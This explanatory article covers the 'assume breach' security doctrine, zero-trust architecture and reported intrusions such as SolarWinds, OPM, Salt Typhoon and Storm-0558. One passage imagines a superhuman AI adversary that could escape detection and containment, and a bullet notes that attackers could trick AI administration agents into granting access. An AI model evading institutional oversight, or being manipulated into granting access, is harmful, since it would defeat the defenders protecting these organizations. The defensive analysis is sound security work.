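# Assume breach and the evidence that well-resourced attackers defeat organizational defenses

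## What assume breach means and where the idea came from

Assume breach is a computer security doctrine in which an organization plans its defense on the premise that an attacker is already inside its systems or soon will be. The organization still tries to keep attackers out, but it also watches for traces of intruders, limits what any one stolen account can reach, and rehearses how to evict an intruder and repair the damage. Microsoft uses the phrase as the name of its own strategy. Its technical documentation describes assume breach as a mindset in which engineers treat all applications, services, identities and networks, including internal ones, as insecure and already compromised.

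Assume breach grew out of dissatisfaction with an older model, in which an organization puts firewalls and login checks between its own network and the internet and gives broad access to anyone who passes them. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare the area behind these checks to an airport's boarding area, where all passengers and staff are trusted. They point out that an attacker who gets past the perimeter can then move around inside it unhindered.

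### Terms, and four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a foreign intelligence service assigns a team to steal designs from a company that develops control software for power turbines. Security specialists call such a team an advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually tied to a state, that pursues a chosen target over a long time. In March the team takes over the company's remote-access server using a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has released a fix. It then collects stored passwords and logs in to one machine after another until it controls an administrator's account. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement.

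In June the team copies the turbine designs. It also wants to tamper with the controllers on the company's test bench, but the bench is behind an air gap, a physical separation from outside networks, and no employee carries an infected USB stick across. In September an analyst notices an administrator logging in at four in the morning. The dwell time, the period from entry to detection, was six months. After the clean-up the company hires a red team, a group authorized to attack an organization to test its defenses. Some tests of this kind skip the break-in. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024) describes how the testing firm TrustedSec starts from an account or laptop that the client supplies and examines only what an attacker could do next.

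Whether the turbine company's defense failed depends on which of four outcomes one has in mind:

- Entry: the attacker gained a foothold.
- Concealment: the attacker stayed hidden.
- Objective reached: the attacker got what it came for.
- Lasting harm: the victim, or someone else, is still worse off after the recovery.

The invented team got in, stayed hidden for six months and met one of its two objectives. It is unclear whether the theft will do lasting harm. If nobody builds a turbine from the stolen designs and no customer leaves, the theft may cost little beyond the clean-up.

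An attacker can achieve some of these four outcomes without the others. A saboteur can do lasting harm in an hour without hiding, and a clumsy intruder can wreck systems without getting what he came for. The outcomes also leave different evidence. A tally of reported breaches counts only the entries that somebody noticed. A red-team report typically covers entry and objective but provides little evidence about lasting harm, because the team must avoid causing any. Writers cite both as proof that defenses fail. Because a high rate of entry can coexist with low rates of the other three outcomes, a reader has to check which outcomes each body of evidence measures.

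### From the dissolving perimeter to federal deadlines

The earliest organized campaign against perimeter security came from corporate customers, who objected mainly because it got in the way of business. The Jericho Forum, a group drawn mostly from large European companies, formed around the start of 2004. *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005) set out its program, with contributions from security staff at Airbus, BP, Rolls-Royce, Royal Mail and others. The paper called the goal "de-perimeterisation". According to the definition quoted in the blog post *The Jericho Forum* (2005), this meant redesigning an organization and its technology so that it could collaborate and trade beyond its existing perimeter.

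The Jericho Forum drew out the security consequence in its *Commandments* of May 2007, writing that every device must be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network and that protection is generally easier the closer it sits to the asset. In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the standards consortium The Open Group, announced that the forum was closing because its message had become common knowledge. Besides the forum, Rose and colleagues credit the US Defense Department's "black core" strategy, which moved attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions.

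The other argument for assuming breach came from actual intrusions. In a later blog post, Microsoft staff date the company's assume-breach strategy to 2009. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company adopted it after seeing other organizations breached despite every attempt at prevention, not because of a breach of its own enterprise or cloud services. Google was responding to an attack on itself. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the redesign of Google's internal access to Operation Aurora, a 2009 advanced persistent threat (APT) attack.

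The idea got its best-known label, "zero trust", in September 2010 in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester. Kindervag (2010) compared the typical corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle, and proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted, wherever it comes from. The report's leading example was a help-desk worker who sold access to credit reports. An insider like this does not need to break through the perimeter, which is one reason the premise applies even to an organization whose outer defenses hold.

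Officials were saying similar things in public by then. In December 2010 Deborah Plunkett, who headed the National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate, told a conference that engineers must build systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, remarked that this idea was hardly new, since good layered security had always allowed for breaches. The new part was that a senior NSA official was saying it. Piore (2012), in *The Secret War*, quoted Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, as saying, "Perimeter defense is finished."

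The most frequently repeated line about assume breach comes from Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA: "Fundamentally, if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in." O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, an extract from a security textbook, dates the line to a 2012 interview and calls it the core of the approach. Hayden's later advice accepted that intruders would get in and focused on defending their objective. CRN's *Former CIA Director Says The Private Sector, Not the Government, Will Protect* reports that he told companies to protect their most valuable data more heavily than the rest, and to lengthen the time an intruder needs to find anything sensitive after getting in.

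Microsoft and Google then described, within weeks of each other, how they were putting the idea into practice. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), dated 11 November, announced a white paper on how the company's red team simulates real breaches of its cloud services so that its defenders can practice detection and response. In December, Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, described Google's decision to remove its privileged internal network and move its corporate applications to the internet. They gave the familiar reason that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has relatively easy access to everything behind it.

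By 2020 the premise had entered a government reference text, in which Rose and colleagues write that zero trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment". Zero trust and assume breach are closely related, but zero trust is an architecture that checks each request for each resource and grants no access because of network location, while assume breach is a premise about the attacker. Microsoft's guidance lists "assume breach" as one of three principles of zero trust, alongside explicit verification and least privilege (giving each user only the access a task needs). A company can adopt the premise without the architecture, for instance by keeping offline backups and drilling its response team.

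Mandates came next. The NIST guideline is advice, but in January 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies, in its memorandum M-22-09, to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of fiscal year 2024. That date has passed. The military's deadlines are still running. Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a set of slides from the official who leads the program at the Department of War (formerly Defense), gives these:

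| Systems (unclassified and secret) | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology (systems that control physical equipment) | Fiscal 2030, notional | Fiscal 2033, notional |

Fiscal 2027 ends on September 30, 2027. All these dates concern adoption. An agency that meets its deadline will have installed an architecture, but that is not yet evidence that intruders stay for less time or take less.

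### Three claims in one slogan

"Assume breach" can mean that a breach is certain, that a breach is likely enough to plan for, or that prevention is not worth paying for. These claims need very different evidence, but speakers switch between them.

Claims that a breach is certain are easy to find. Microsoft's documentation treats major security events "not as a matter of if, but when". Gordon Snow, then an assistant director of the FBI, told Piore that organizations which believe they have had no intrusion are "just not aware of it yet". No evidence could disprove Snow's claim, because finding an intrusion and finding none both count as confirmation. Even a very long list of victims would not prove that intruders will get into every organization.

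However, a defender does not need to be certain of a breach to plan for one. *Lessons Learned*, Shinder's post for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, argues that because breaches may occur whatever the company does to prevent them, it should assume that one is present or imminent and plan to contain it. Rose and colleagues likewise want every asset to act *as if* an attacker were on the network, which is a design rule rather than a forecast.

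Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) reports that Hayden, in a talk that year, treated risk as a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. He argued that the field had spent most of its history on vulnerability, but that consequence now mattered most. In a hypothetical example, a company with a 10 percent chance each year of a $50 million breach has an expected loss of $5 million a year. Measures that halve the damage after entry save an average of $2.5 million a year, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that, even though no breach occurs in nine years out of ten.

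The same multiplication is a reason not to give up on prevention. Measures that halve the chance of entry also save $2.5 million a year, or $1.25 million if the company has already halved the damage. Inner defenses therefore reduce the value of the outer ones but don't eliminate it.

A better argument for the third claim is that spending more may not reduce the chance of entry when the attacker is good enough. Against a team with a stock of zero-days, another firewall might change nothing. Hayden had answered this when Spencer Michels of the PBS NewsHour interviewed him for *Hackers Force Internet Users to Learn Self-Defense*. He said that probably nobody can build a defense that stops everyone, but that a good one stops many adversaries and makes attacks more expensive for the others. An organization can't choose its attackers, and if it stopped keeping out the ordinary ones, its analysts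 would have to find the APT among them.

Some people do make the third claim. Security Magazine carried advice to work on hygiene and resilience "instead of focusing on preventing breaches". John Walton, a security manager at Microsoft, came close to making the claim in a talk in Sydney: "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it." But according to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, he was describing exercises meant to slow attackers down and speed up the response. He had also said that most of his money used to go to prevention, which suggests a milder point about where additional money should go. Shinder makes that point explicitly in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, inviting customers to consider moving resources toward detection and response.

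None of the official texts goes further than this. The Microsoft page that says "when" also calls prevention a critical part of any organization's operations, and a Microsoft brief on its defense center names protection as the company's first commitment, ahead of detection and response. Rose and colleagues define the goal of zero trust as preventing unauthorized access to data and services, and expect most organizations to run it alongside a perimeter. Even the Jericho Forum, which called the perimeter's decline inevitable, accepted that boundary firewalls may continue to provide basic protection. Some of the wording suggests that a breach is close to certain, but the advice holds as long as a breach is likely enough to plan for.

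A defender who assumes breach accepts that attackers will get in and tries to detect them, keep them from their objective and recover afterward. This approach took shape against human attackers. Bianco, a researcher at the security vendor Cisco Talos, argues in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* that it depended on attackers being human, because human analysts cannot detect and respond in time to an attack that takes minutes rather than weeks. A superhuman adversary, meaning a hypothetical AI agent that outperforms the best human organizations at planning, hacking and persuasion, would strain the approach far more than speed alone would. It is unclear whether an institution could still detect such an adversary, keep it from its objective or recover once it got in.

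## How a defense that assumes breach works

The first defense is to limit what each account or machine can reach, which restricts an intruder who has taken one over even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. Defenders also monitor for intrusions, investigate them, isolate affected systems, evict the intruder and restore the systems, roughly in that order.

### From the first stolen account to the backups

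Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with the first stolen account. Rose and colleagues want organizations to assign privileges person by person, not simply by role. A clerk who only needs to read salary records then can't change them, and neither can a thief who steals the clerk's login. Access can also be temporary. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 trial networks that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology vendors. In one scenario, a user gets access for part of a single business process and loses it when the process ends.

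Segmentation divides the network so that control of one machine does not give access to others. Micro-segmentation, the finest-grained form, puts a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources. Older systems that cannot communicate with their own gateway have to share one, which may let users see resources they have no right to open. Segmentation is useful even if an intruder eventually gets through it. NIST's current guideline on handling breaches, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), points out that obstacles to lateral movement slow attackers down and so reduce the damage.

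Monitoring has to cover more than the network. Nelson and colleagues recommend watching computers, user accounts, buildings and outside service providers at all times, along with decoys such as a fake account that no employee has reason to use. Each machine should constantly send its logs to a small number of log servers. Software there can combine traces from several sources, and the copies survive if an intruder wipes the machine. Because the servers collect far more events than people can read, other software filters them down to a number that analysts can examine. The filter has to be strict enough to limit false alarms without removing the events that would reveal an intruder.

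Microsoft divides the work after a breach into seven steps. Defenders gather the evidence the intruder left, recognize it as a sign of compromise, alert the engineers responsible, decide which alerts to investigate, determine how far the breach extends, plan how to contain or evict the intruder, and carry out the plan. Nelson and colleagues write that determining the extent is often among the hardest parts, and warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked.

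Defenders who discover an intruder must decide when to act. If they cut off the one compromised machine they know about, they may warn an attacker who holds three others. They will learn more by waiting, but the attacker may use the delay to gain further access. Some organizations redirect the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can observe the intrusion. Nelson and colleagues advise response teams to talk to their lawyers before trying this.

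Isolation stops an intrusion from spreading. Defenders can move a compromised laptop to a separate network or quarantine malware, and they can configure security software to do some of this automatically. Eviction takes longer because defenders must delete the intruder's tools, disable the stolen accounts and fix every flaw the intruder used, on every affected machine.

The defenders then restore the systems from clean backups. They have to check the backups for signs of compromise first, because if an intruder had access for six months, the backups from those months may be compromised too. If the intruder is highly sophisticated and the defenders have not fully uncovered the methods used, they may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Nelson and colleagues write that response and recovery usually took a day or two in 2012, when NIST published the previous edition of the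 guideline, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### Zero trust as NIST describes it

On older networks, administrators mostly wrote access rules in advance and enforced them at a few choke points. Zero trust moves the decision to the moment of each request and places the check as close to the resource as possible. Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that a given organization may not fully reach:

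1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organization secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy governs access, taking into account the state of the user's identity, the application and the device, and possibly behavior and circumstances such as the time of day.
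5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It verifies identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating them while the session lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses this to improve security.

Three components put the tenets into practice. Suppose a clerk opens the personnel database on a company laptop. A policy enforcement point, which here consists of software on the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator. The administrator, a program, passes it to the policy engine, which grants or denies access and logs the result. If the engine grants access, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and the gateway. It can close the channel later if the session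 times out or a security alert arrives. The components communicate over a network that is logically separate from the one used for ordinary work, so a compromised laptop cannot reach the policy engine directly.

The policy engine uses several kinds of information. The request shows which resource the user wants and which software sent the request. Databases provide the user's privileges and the known condition of the device, such as missing software updates. Each resource has its own minimum requirements, such as a second login factor or a ban on connections from abroad. Outside feeds provide information about current attacks.

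Rose and colleagues distinguish two ways to turn these signals into a decision. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every item on a list. A score-based algorithm weights the signals, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. In a hypothetical example, identity has a weight of 0.5, device condition 0.3 and normal behavior 0.2, and each signal runs from 0 to 1. A correct login on a healthy laptop at a very unusual hour might get 1, 1 and 0.2:

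0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

That is enough for a calendar with a threshold of 0.7, but not for a design archive with a threshold of 0.9. The same login on an unknown device, with a device score of 0, gets 0.54, which is too low for either.

The algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or compare it with the user's recent history. Rose and colleagues prefer the second, "contextual" kind. If a personnel clerk normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert when the count passes 100, whereas an algorithm that evaluates each request alone would flag none of them.

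### One stolen login on two networks

Suppose the intelligence team in the turbine company example tricks a personnel clerk into typing her password and one-time code into a fake login page. The team wants the turbine designs, which the clerk never uses in her work.

On a perimeter network, the team first logs in to the remote-access server, which records this as one successful login by a real employee. The team's computer now has an internal address and can reach most of what an office computer can reach. Next the team scans the network and finds file servers, printers and the engineers' machines. The perimeter firewall records nothing, because the scan never crosses it.

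The team then finds an administrator's password in an old maintenance script in a shared folder and uses it to log in to one machine after another. Each machine records an ordinary administrator login, and nobody compares the logs. Finally, the team copies the designs out of the company. The firewall logs a large outgoing transfer, the most conspicuous record so far, but nobody reads it until after the designs are gone.

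On a zero-trust network, the team tries the same login from its own computer. The account is valid but the device is unknown, so the policy engine denies access to the personnel database and logs the account, the device and the time, giving defenders a useful record of the attempt.

So the team infects the clerk's company laptop and waits for her to log in. Because the account and the device are now both genuine, the team can open her email and the personnel database, and the engine logs each request as approved. The design archive does not appear in a scan, because it accepts connections only through its gateway. If the team tries to open it anyway, the engine denies and logs the request. Borchert and colleagues include scenarios in which the system also responds to such an attempt by revoking access it had already granted the user, even in the middle of a session.

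A patient team would instead read 30 personnel records a day, as the clerk does, reaching 3,000 in 100 working days, or about five months. A contextual algorithm would have little to flag, although the log contains every request. The records show which engineers work on turbines and whom they report to, which helps the team write a convincing message to one of them. Once the team controls that engineer's laptop and account, it opens the designs the way she does.

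The zero-trust network blocked the direct route and forced the team to compromise a second, better-chosen person. It also produced months of records in which an analyst might have noticed something suspicious. The designs were still reachable, because someone at the company has to be able to open them. The difference between the two networks would be smaller at most real companies, because the perimeter network in the example is unusually open and, as Rose and colleagues note, many organizations already have some elements of zero trust.

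### The architecture's own weak points

The most serious weakness of this design is that whoever controls the policy engine and the policy administrator controls access to everything behind them, because resources can communicate only with the approval of these two components. Rose and colleagues write that a person with configuration rights could make unapproved changes to the engine's rules, and that a compromised policy administrator could let in devices it would otherwise refuse. They recommend monitoring both components, and logging and auditing every change. But if an intruder rewrites a rule to allow their own requests, the engine will log those requests as approved, and only the record of the rule change will show that anything is wrong.

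Misuse of legitimate access is harder to fix. Rose and colleagues accept that an attacker with a personnel employee's login and company device may still be able to read the employee database, as may a dishonest employee. They expect attackers to concentrate on accounts that already have access to what they want. Tighter privileges reduce the number of such accounts, but some must remain as long as the data is in use.

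The other weaknesses they list concern what the architecture depends on:

- An attacker who floods the policy administrator with traffic, or a cloud provider that takes it offline by mistake, can stop the whole organization from working.
- The stored traffic records and access rules show an attacker how the network is laid out and which accounts are worth stealing.
- Software agents that help to administer the network, including AI, may log in with weaker credentials than a human administrator, and an attacker might trick them into granting access.
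- Attackers may go for the older systems that an organization still runs alongside zero trust.

Borchert and colleagues found a further problem when they assembled real products. A zero-trust network often has several decision points from different vendors, and these typically do not share information. One may record that a laptop fails its security checks while another records that the laptop's user is behaving suspiciously, but neither has both facts. One trial network could not calculate confidence scores because no participating vendor offered a scoring product compatible with its policy engine.

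In 2020 Rose and colleagues judged that zero-trust products were not yet mature enough for widespread adoption. They also listed a research question about what a successful compromise of a zero-trust network looks like. The 19 trial networks show that organizations can now build the architecture from commercial products, but functional demonstrations in a laboratory provide little evidence of how well it withstands a determined attacker. Authorized attack tests are needed to assess that.

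### Five conditions for the defense to work

The mechanisms above work only under certain conditions. NIST does not set them out as a list, but five follow from the way the parts fit together:

- Readable traces: the intruder's actions leave records that the defenders collect, that the intruder cannot erase or forge, and that somebody can tell apart from normal activity.
- Enough time: the defenders detect and contain the intruder before the intruder reaches the objective.
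- A trusted core: the identity service, the access-decision software, the logs and the backups stay under the defenders' control.
- Removal and repair: the defenders can close every foothold and undo the damage.
- A cost to the intruder: each attempt uses up or endangers something the intruder values.

An organization can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and can meet it against one attacker but not another.

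Without readable traces of an intrusion, defenders never start to respond. Gateways and privilege limits still restrict what the intruder can reach, but the intruder has unlimited time to look for a way around them. Defenders can miss the traces even when the logs are complete, as happened when the team read 30 records a day. They also miss intrusions on devices that nobody monitors, and detection is harder when they can't read the traffic. Rose and colleagues warn that an organization's analysis tools may be unable to read much of its traffic, possibly most of it. Analysts then have to work from details such as where a message came from and where it went.

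The time condition can be written as an inequality. Let D be the dwell time, C the time from detection to containment, and O the time from entry to the objective. The defenders keep the intruder from the objective if

D + C < O

Monitoring shortens the time to detect an intrusion (D), rehearsal and automatic isolation shorten the time to contain it (C), and segmentation lengthens the time the attacker needs to do damage (O). In the original turbine example, D was six months and O was three, so even an instant response would have come three months too late. When D + C exceeds O, defenders can only prevent losses after the first.

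Defenders cannot take the premise completely literally, because they need a trusted core. Microsoft's version treats all services and identities as already compromised, yet defenders must still trust the system that sends their eviction commands and the backup that restores their files. Zero trust therefore concentrates trust in a few components instead of eliminating it. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* explains that many of the identity, device-security and analytics systems behind the policy engine are complex infrastructures, although they look like simple plug-ins on a diagram. An intruder who takes the core can make the defense's other conditions fail too, by altering the traces, approving their own requests, and corrupting the backups needed for repair.

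If defenders miss a foothold when removing an intruder, the intruder comes back through it and the clean-up starts again. Some damage also can't be repaired. Defenders can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't make a stolen design secret again. An organization that mainly worries about theft therefore gains little from repair and depends almost entirely on stopping the intruder in time.

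The fifth condition concerns repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts will therefore probably lose to an attacker who can keep trying without penalty.

Detection can deter attackers if it makes attempts expensive. An attacker who is caught may lose a zero-day, a hidden foothold or its anonymity. Nelson and colleagues add that attackers have to pay to develop or buy their tools, and that organizations reduce the return on that spending when they share detection techniques. If success is worth $10 million to an attacker, an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success is worth spending up to $100,000 on. A defense that pushes the cost of an attempt above that gives a financially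 motivated attacker a reason to stop. A state that wants a particular secret may value it far more and keep going.

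## Case reports of well-defended organizations that were breached

The seven cases below describe what capable attackers have done to organizations that had reason to expect them. In five, the attackers broke into computer networks, and in the other two they mainly exploited how an organization hires people or comes to trust them. The accounts come from official inquiries, the victims and, where neither has published anything, outside researchers. The attackers usually reached their objective. Some readers conclude from this that a determined state can get into any organization, while others conclude that these organizations had neglected basic precautions.

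### Entry through a trusted supplier

Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), crossed the air gap around the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Its makers designed it to damage the plant's centrifuges. Journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the code for the security company Symantec and, in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, traced its spread to five organizations with a presence in Iran. Somebody with access to the plant then probably carried it in on a USB stick or a laptop. Zetter and Modderkolk later reported for Yahoo News that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped to get it inside.

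Stuxnet used four zero-days, and stolen digital certificates made parts of it look like software from legitimate manufacturers. Once it reached the right controllers, it sped the centrifuges' rotors up from about 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 and later slowed them almost to a standstill, while the operators' screens showed normal values. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. That version had been spreading for about a year, and Symantec later identified an earlier one from 2007.

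The attackers therefore got in, concealed their activity and achieved at least part of their objective. Albright, Brannan and Walrond, of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and went on expanding its enrichment program, so Stuxnet probably didn't do much lasting harm. Iran has not published an inquiry, so outsiders have to infer the damage from the code and inspectors' counts of centrifuges.

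Customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors large networks, installed attackers' code as part of a routine update. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to SolarWinds' timeline, the attackers were in its network by September 2019. They added a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, to Orion while the company's servers were building the program, so SolarWinds signed the altered version as genuine. Customers began receiving it in March 2020. On each new machine, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, checked for security tools, and then contacted the attackers in traffic that resembled Orion's own. SolarWinds never established for certain how the attackers first got in.

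About 18,000 customers installed the altered update. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said that the intruders had gone further in nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Counting every customer that installed the update therefore gives a total about 165 times as high as counting only those in which the attackers went further. Because the attackers chose which customers to pursue, the difference does not show that the other customers' defenses worked.

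The security company FireEye, one of the customers, discovered the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account for the second login step. The employee told them the phone was not his, and they traced the intrusion back to Orion. Six months earlier, in May, US Justice Department staff had seen an Orion server contacting an unfamiliar address. The department consulted outside investigators and SolarWinds, but none of them found the backdoor, as Zetter reported in Wired in 2023.

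The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending US civilian agencies, ordered them to disconnect Orion immediately. Agencies where the intruders had moved beyond Orion had to rebuild systems and replace passwords and keys. The government has not said publicly how much the theft of emails and documents has harmed it.

### Intruders who were hard to remove

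The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found and removed one intruder but lost its most sensitive files to another. The files were background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances, and they covered applicants' debts, relatives and past drug use. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, reconstructs the theft. According to SecurityWeek, OPM's inspector general had warned since at least 2005 that the agency's systems were highly vulnerable. In March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had seen data leaving OPM's network.

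OPM's staff then chose to watch the intruder rather than act at once. They watched for about two months and removed the intruder in a single operation at the end of May. The operation missed a second intruder, who had logged in with a contractor's credentials on May 7. The second intruder copied the background files in July and August, and OPM did not find the intrusion until April 2015. In the time condition, O was about two months and D was eleven months.

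CyberScoop reported earlier traces of the OPM intrusion, including a first known breach in November 2013 and malware from 2012 that US-CERT found. The thieves, whom investigators link to China, took background files on 21.5 million people and fingerprints of 5.6 million. OPM paid for years of identity-theft monitoring, but stolen fingerprints cannot be replaced. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes committee staff, who wrote that nobody will ever truly know the damage to US intelligence.

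Telecom companies have faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale since 2024, when the public learned of a Chinese espionage group called Salt Typhoon. In *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), agencies from 13 countries described the methods of Salt Typhoon or a group that overlaps with it. They reported that the attackers had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and firewalls, including one from 2018. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. But the agencies called the attackers' initial access methods a critical information gap, so they may have missed some.

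Routers are part of a telecom company's trusted core. Once the attackers controlled one, they added their own addresses to its list of permitted connections, opened extra ports and built encrypted tunnels. Some of these techniques made their activity appear in the logs as coming from inside the network. The attackers also moved from one company to the next over the private links between providers.

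A CISA official told CyberScoop, for *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*, that none of the victims had noticed the intrusions. Some of the largest carriers first heard of Salt Typhoon by name from a Wall Street Journal article. CISA's analysts had seen the group earlier on federal networks, according to Nextgov's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025). US officials cited by Cybersecurity Dive said the campaign had been under way for up to two years, and the 13 countries' agencies date the wider activity to at least 2021.

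CyberScoop reports that Salt Typhoon took the data of around 80 companies and more than a million people. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* lists nine US carriers as targets and reports that the group took call recordings and a large set of call records. The group also targeted the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

It is much less clear whether the intruders have left. Neuberger said in December 2024 that no carrier was believed to have fully removed them, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). Weeks later the major carriers announced that their networks were clean. Specialists quoted in SC Media's *Salt Typhoon likely to remain in US telco networks forever, experts say* doubted that anyone could know, because investigators had published too few traces of the intruders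 to search for. Senator Maria Cantwell then asked AT&T and Verizon for the security reviews behind their claims. Both companies refused and stopped the reviewing firm from releasing the reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026).

Salt Typhoon is still active in late 2026. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* relays reports that the group reached the email accounts of congressional staff, an intrusion that came to light in December 2025. The group had also reportedly spent almost a year inside National Guard networks before that. Researchers at the security company ESET have since found that about 90 percent of its recent activity is in Latin America, according to TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon spotted probing Latin American orgs with SparroWocky backdoor*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept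 footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that three Chinese state carriers still have equipment in the US and that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. House investigators do not allege that the carriers' employees took part.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

In 2023 attackers took over part of the trusted core of Microsoft, which had made assume breach its strategy 14 years earlier. The main source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. It interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation, which makes its report the most thorough of the seven accounts.

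When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, an identity service issues a token, a small piece of data that proves the login, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can create a valid token for any user without a password. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in the checking software, mail servers for businesses and governments also accepted tokens signed with this key. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

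Storm-0558 used this access against 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The earliest activity investigators found dates from May 15, 2023, but the intrusion may have begun sooner, because the usual logs went back only 30 days. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

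The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. An alert that the department's staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" helped them detect it on June 15. The alert relied on a log of every mailbox item opened, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The analysts investigated even though the activity could have been normal and earlier alerts of the same kind had been false alarms. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected computers, and did not recognize until June 26 that somebody outside the company was issuing tokens.

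Microsoft then quickly revoked the key, fixed the flaw and issued new keys, completing the work by July 3. This made access harder for Storm-0558, but the group did not give up. Almost as soon as the key stopped working, it tried to get back into the same mailboxes with deceptive emails. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the group's covert network had also forced it to use simpler servers, which were easier to identify.

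Microsoft has never found out how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Its staff tested 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It later realized that it had no evidence of such a file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Its best guess is that the group took the key in 2021, when it entered Microsoft's network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had acquired. If that is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The board pointed out that Microsoft can't know whether it has closed the gap without knowing how it lost the key.

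### Attackers who got hired or earned trust

North Korean IT workers have worked for hundreds of American companies under stolen identities. They apply for remote jobs and pass video interviews, and accomplices in the US receive the company laptops and keep them running at home. An Arizona woman who ran one of these "laptop farms" received a prison sentence in 2025. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 US companies and earned over $17 million between 2020 and 2023. The victims included a large television network and an aerospace manufacturer.

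The four outcomes look different when the attacker is a hired worker. The company grants the entry, and the worker stays hidden by doing the job. The usual objective is the salary, which the US government says helps to fund North Korea's weapons programs, although some workers have also stolen data and demanded money for it. If the worker does only the programming they were hired to do, the employer may suffer no lasting harm. But the same worker could have used their access to copy designs or sabotage a product.

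KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognize deception, described in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024) how it hired an impostor as an engineer. Four video interviews and a background check failed to expose him, because he used a real but stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. He began loading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived. Security staff saw the alert, contacted him, got evasive answers and isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first activity. KnowBe4 gives new employees very little access, and it reported no loss of data.

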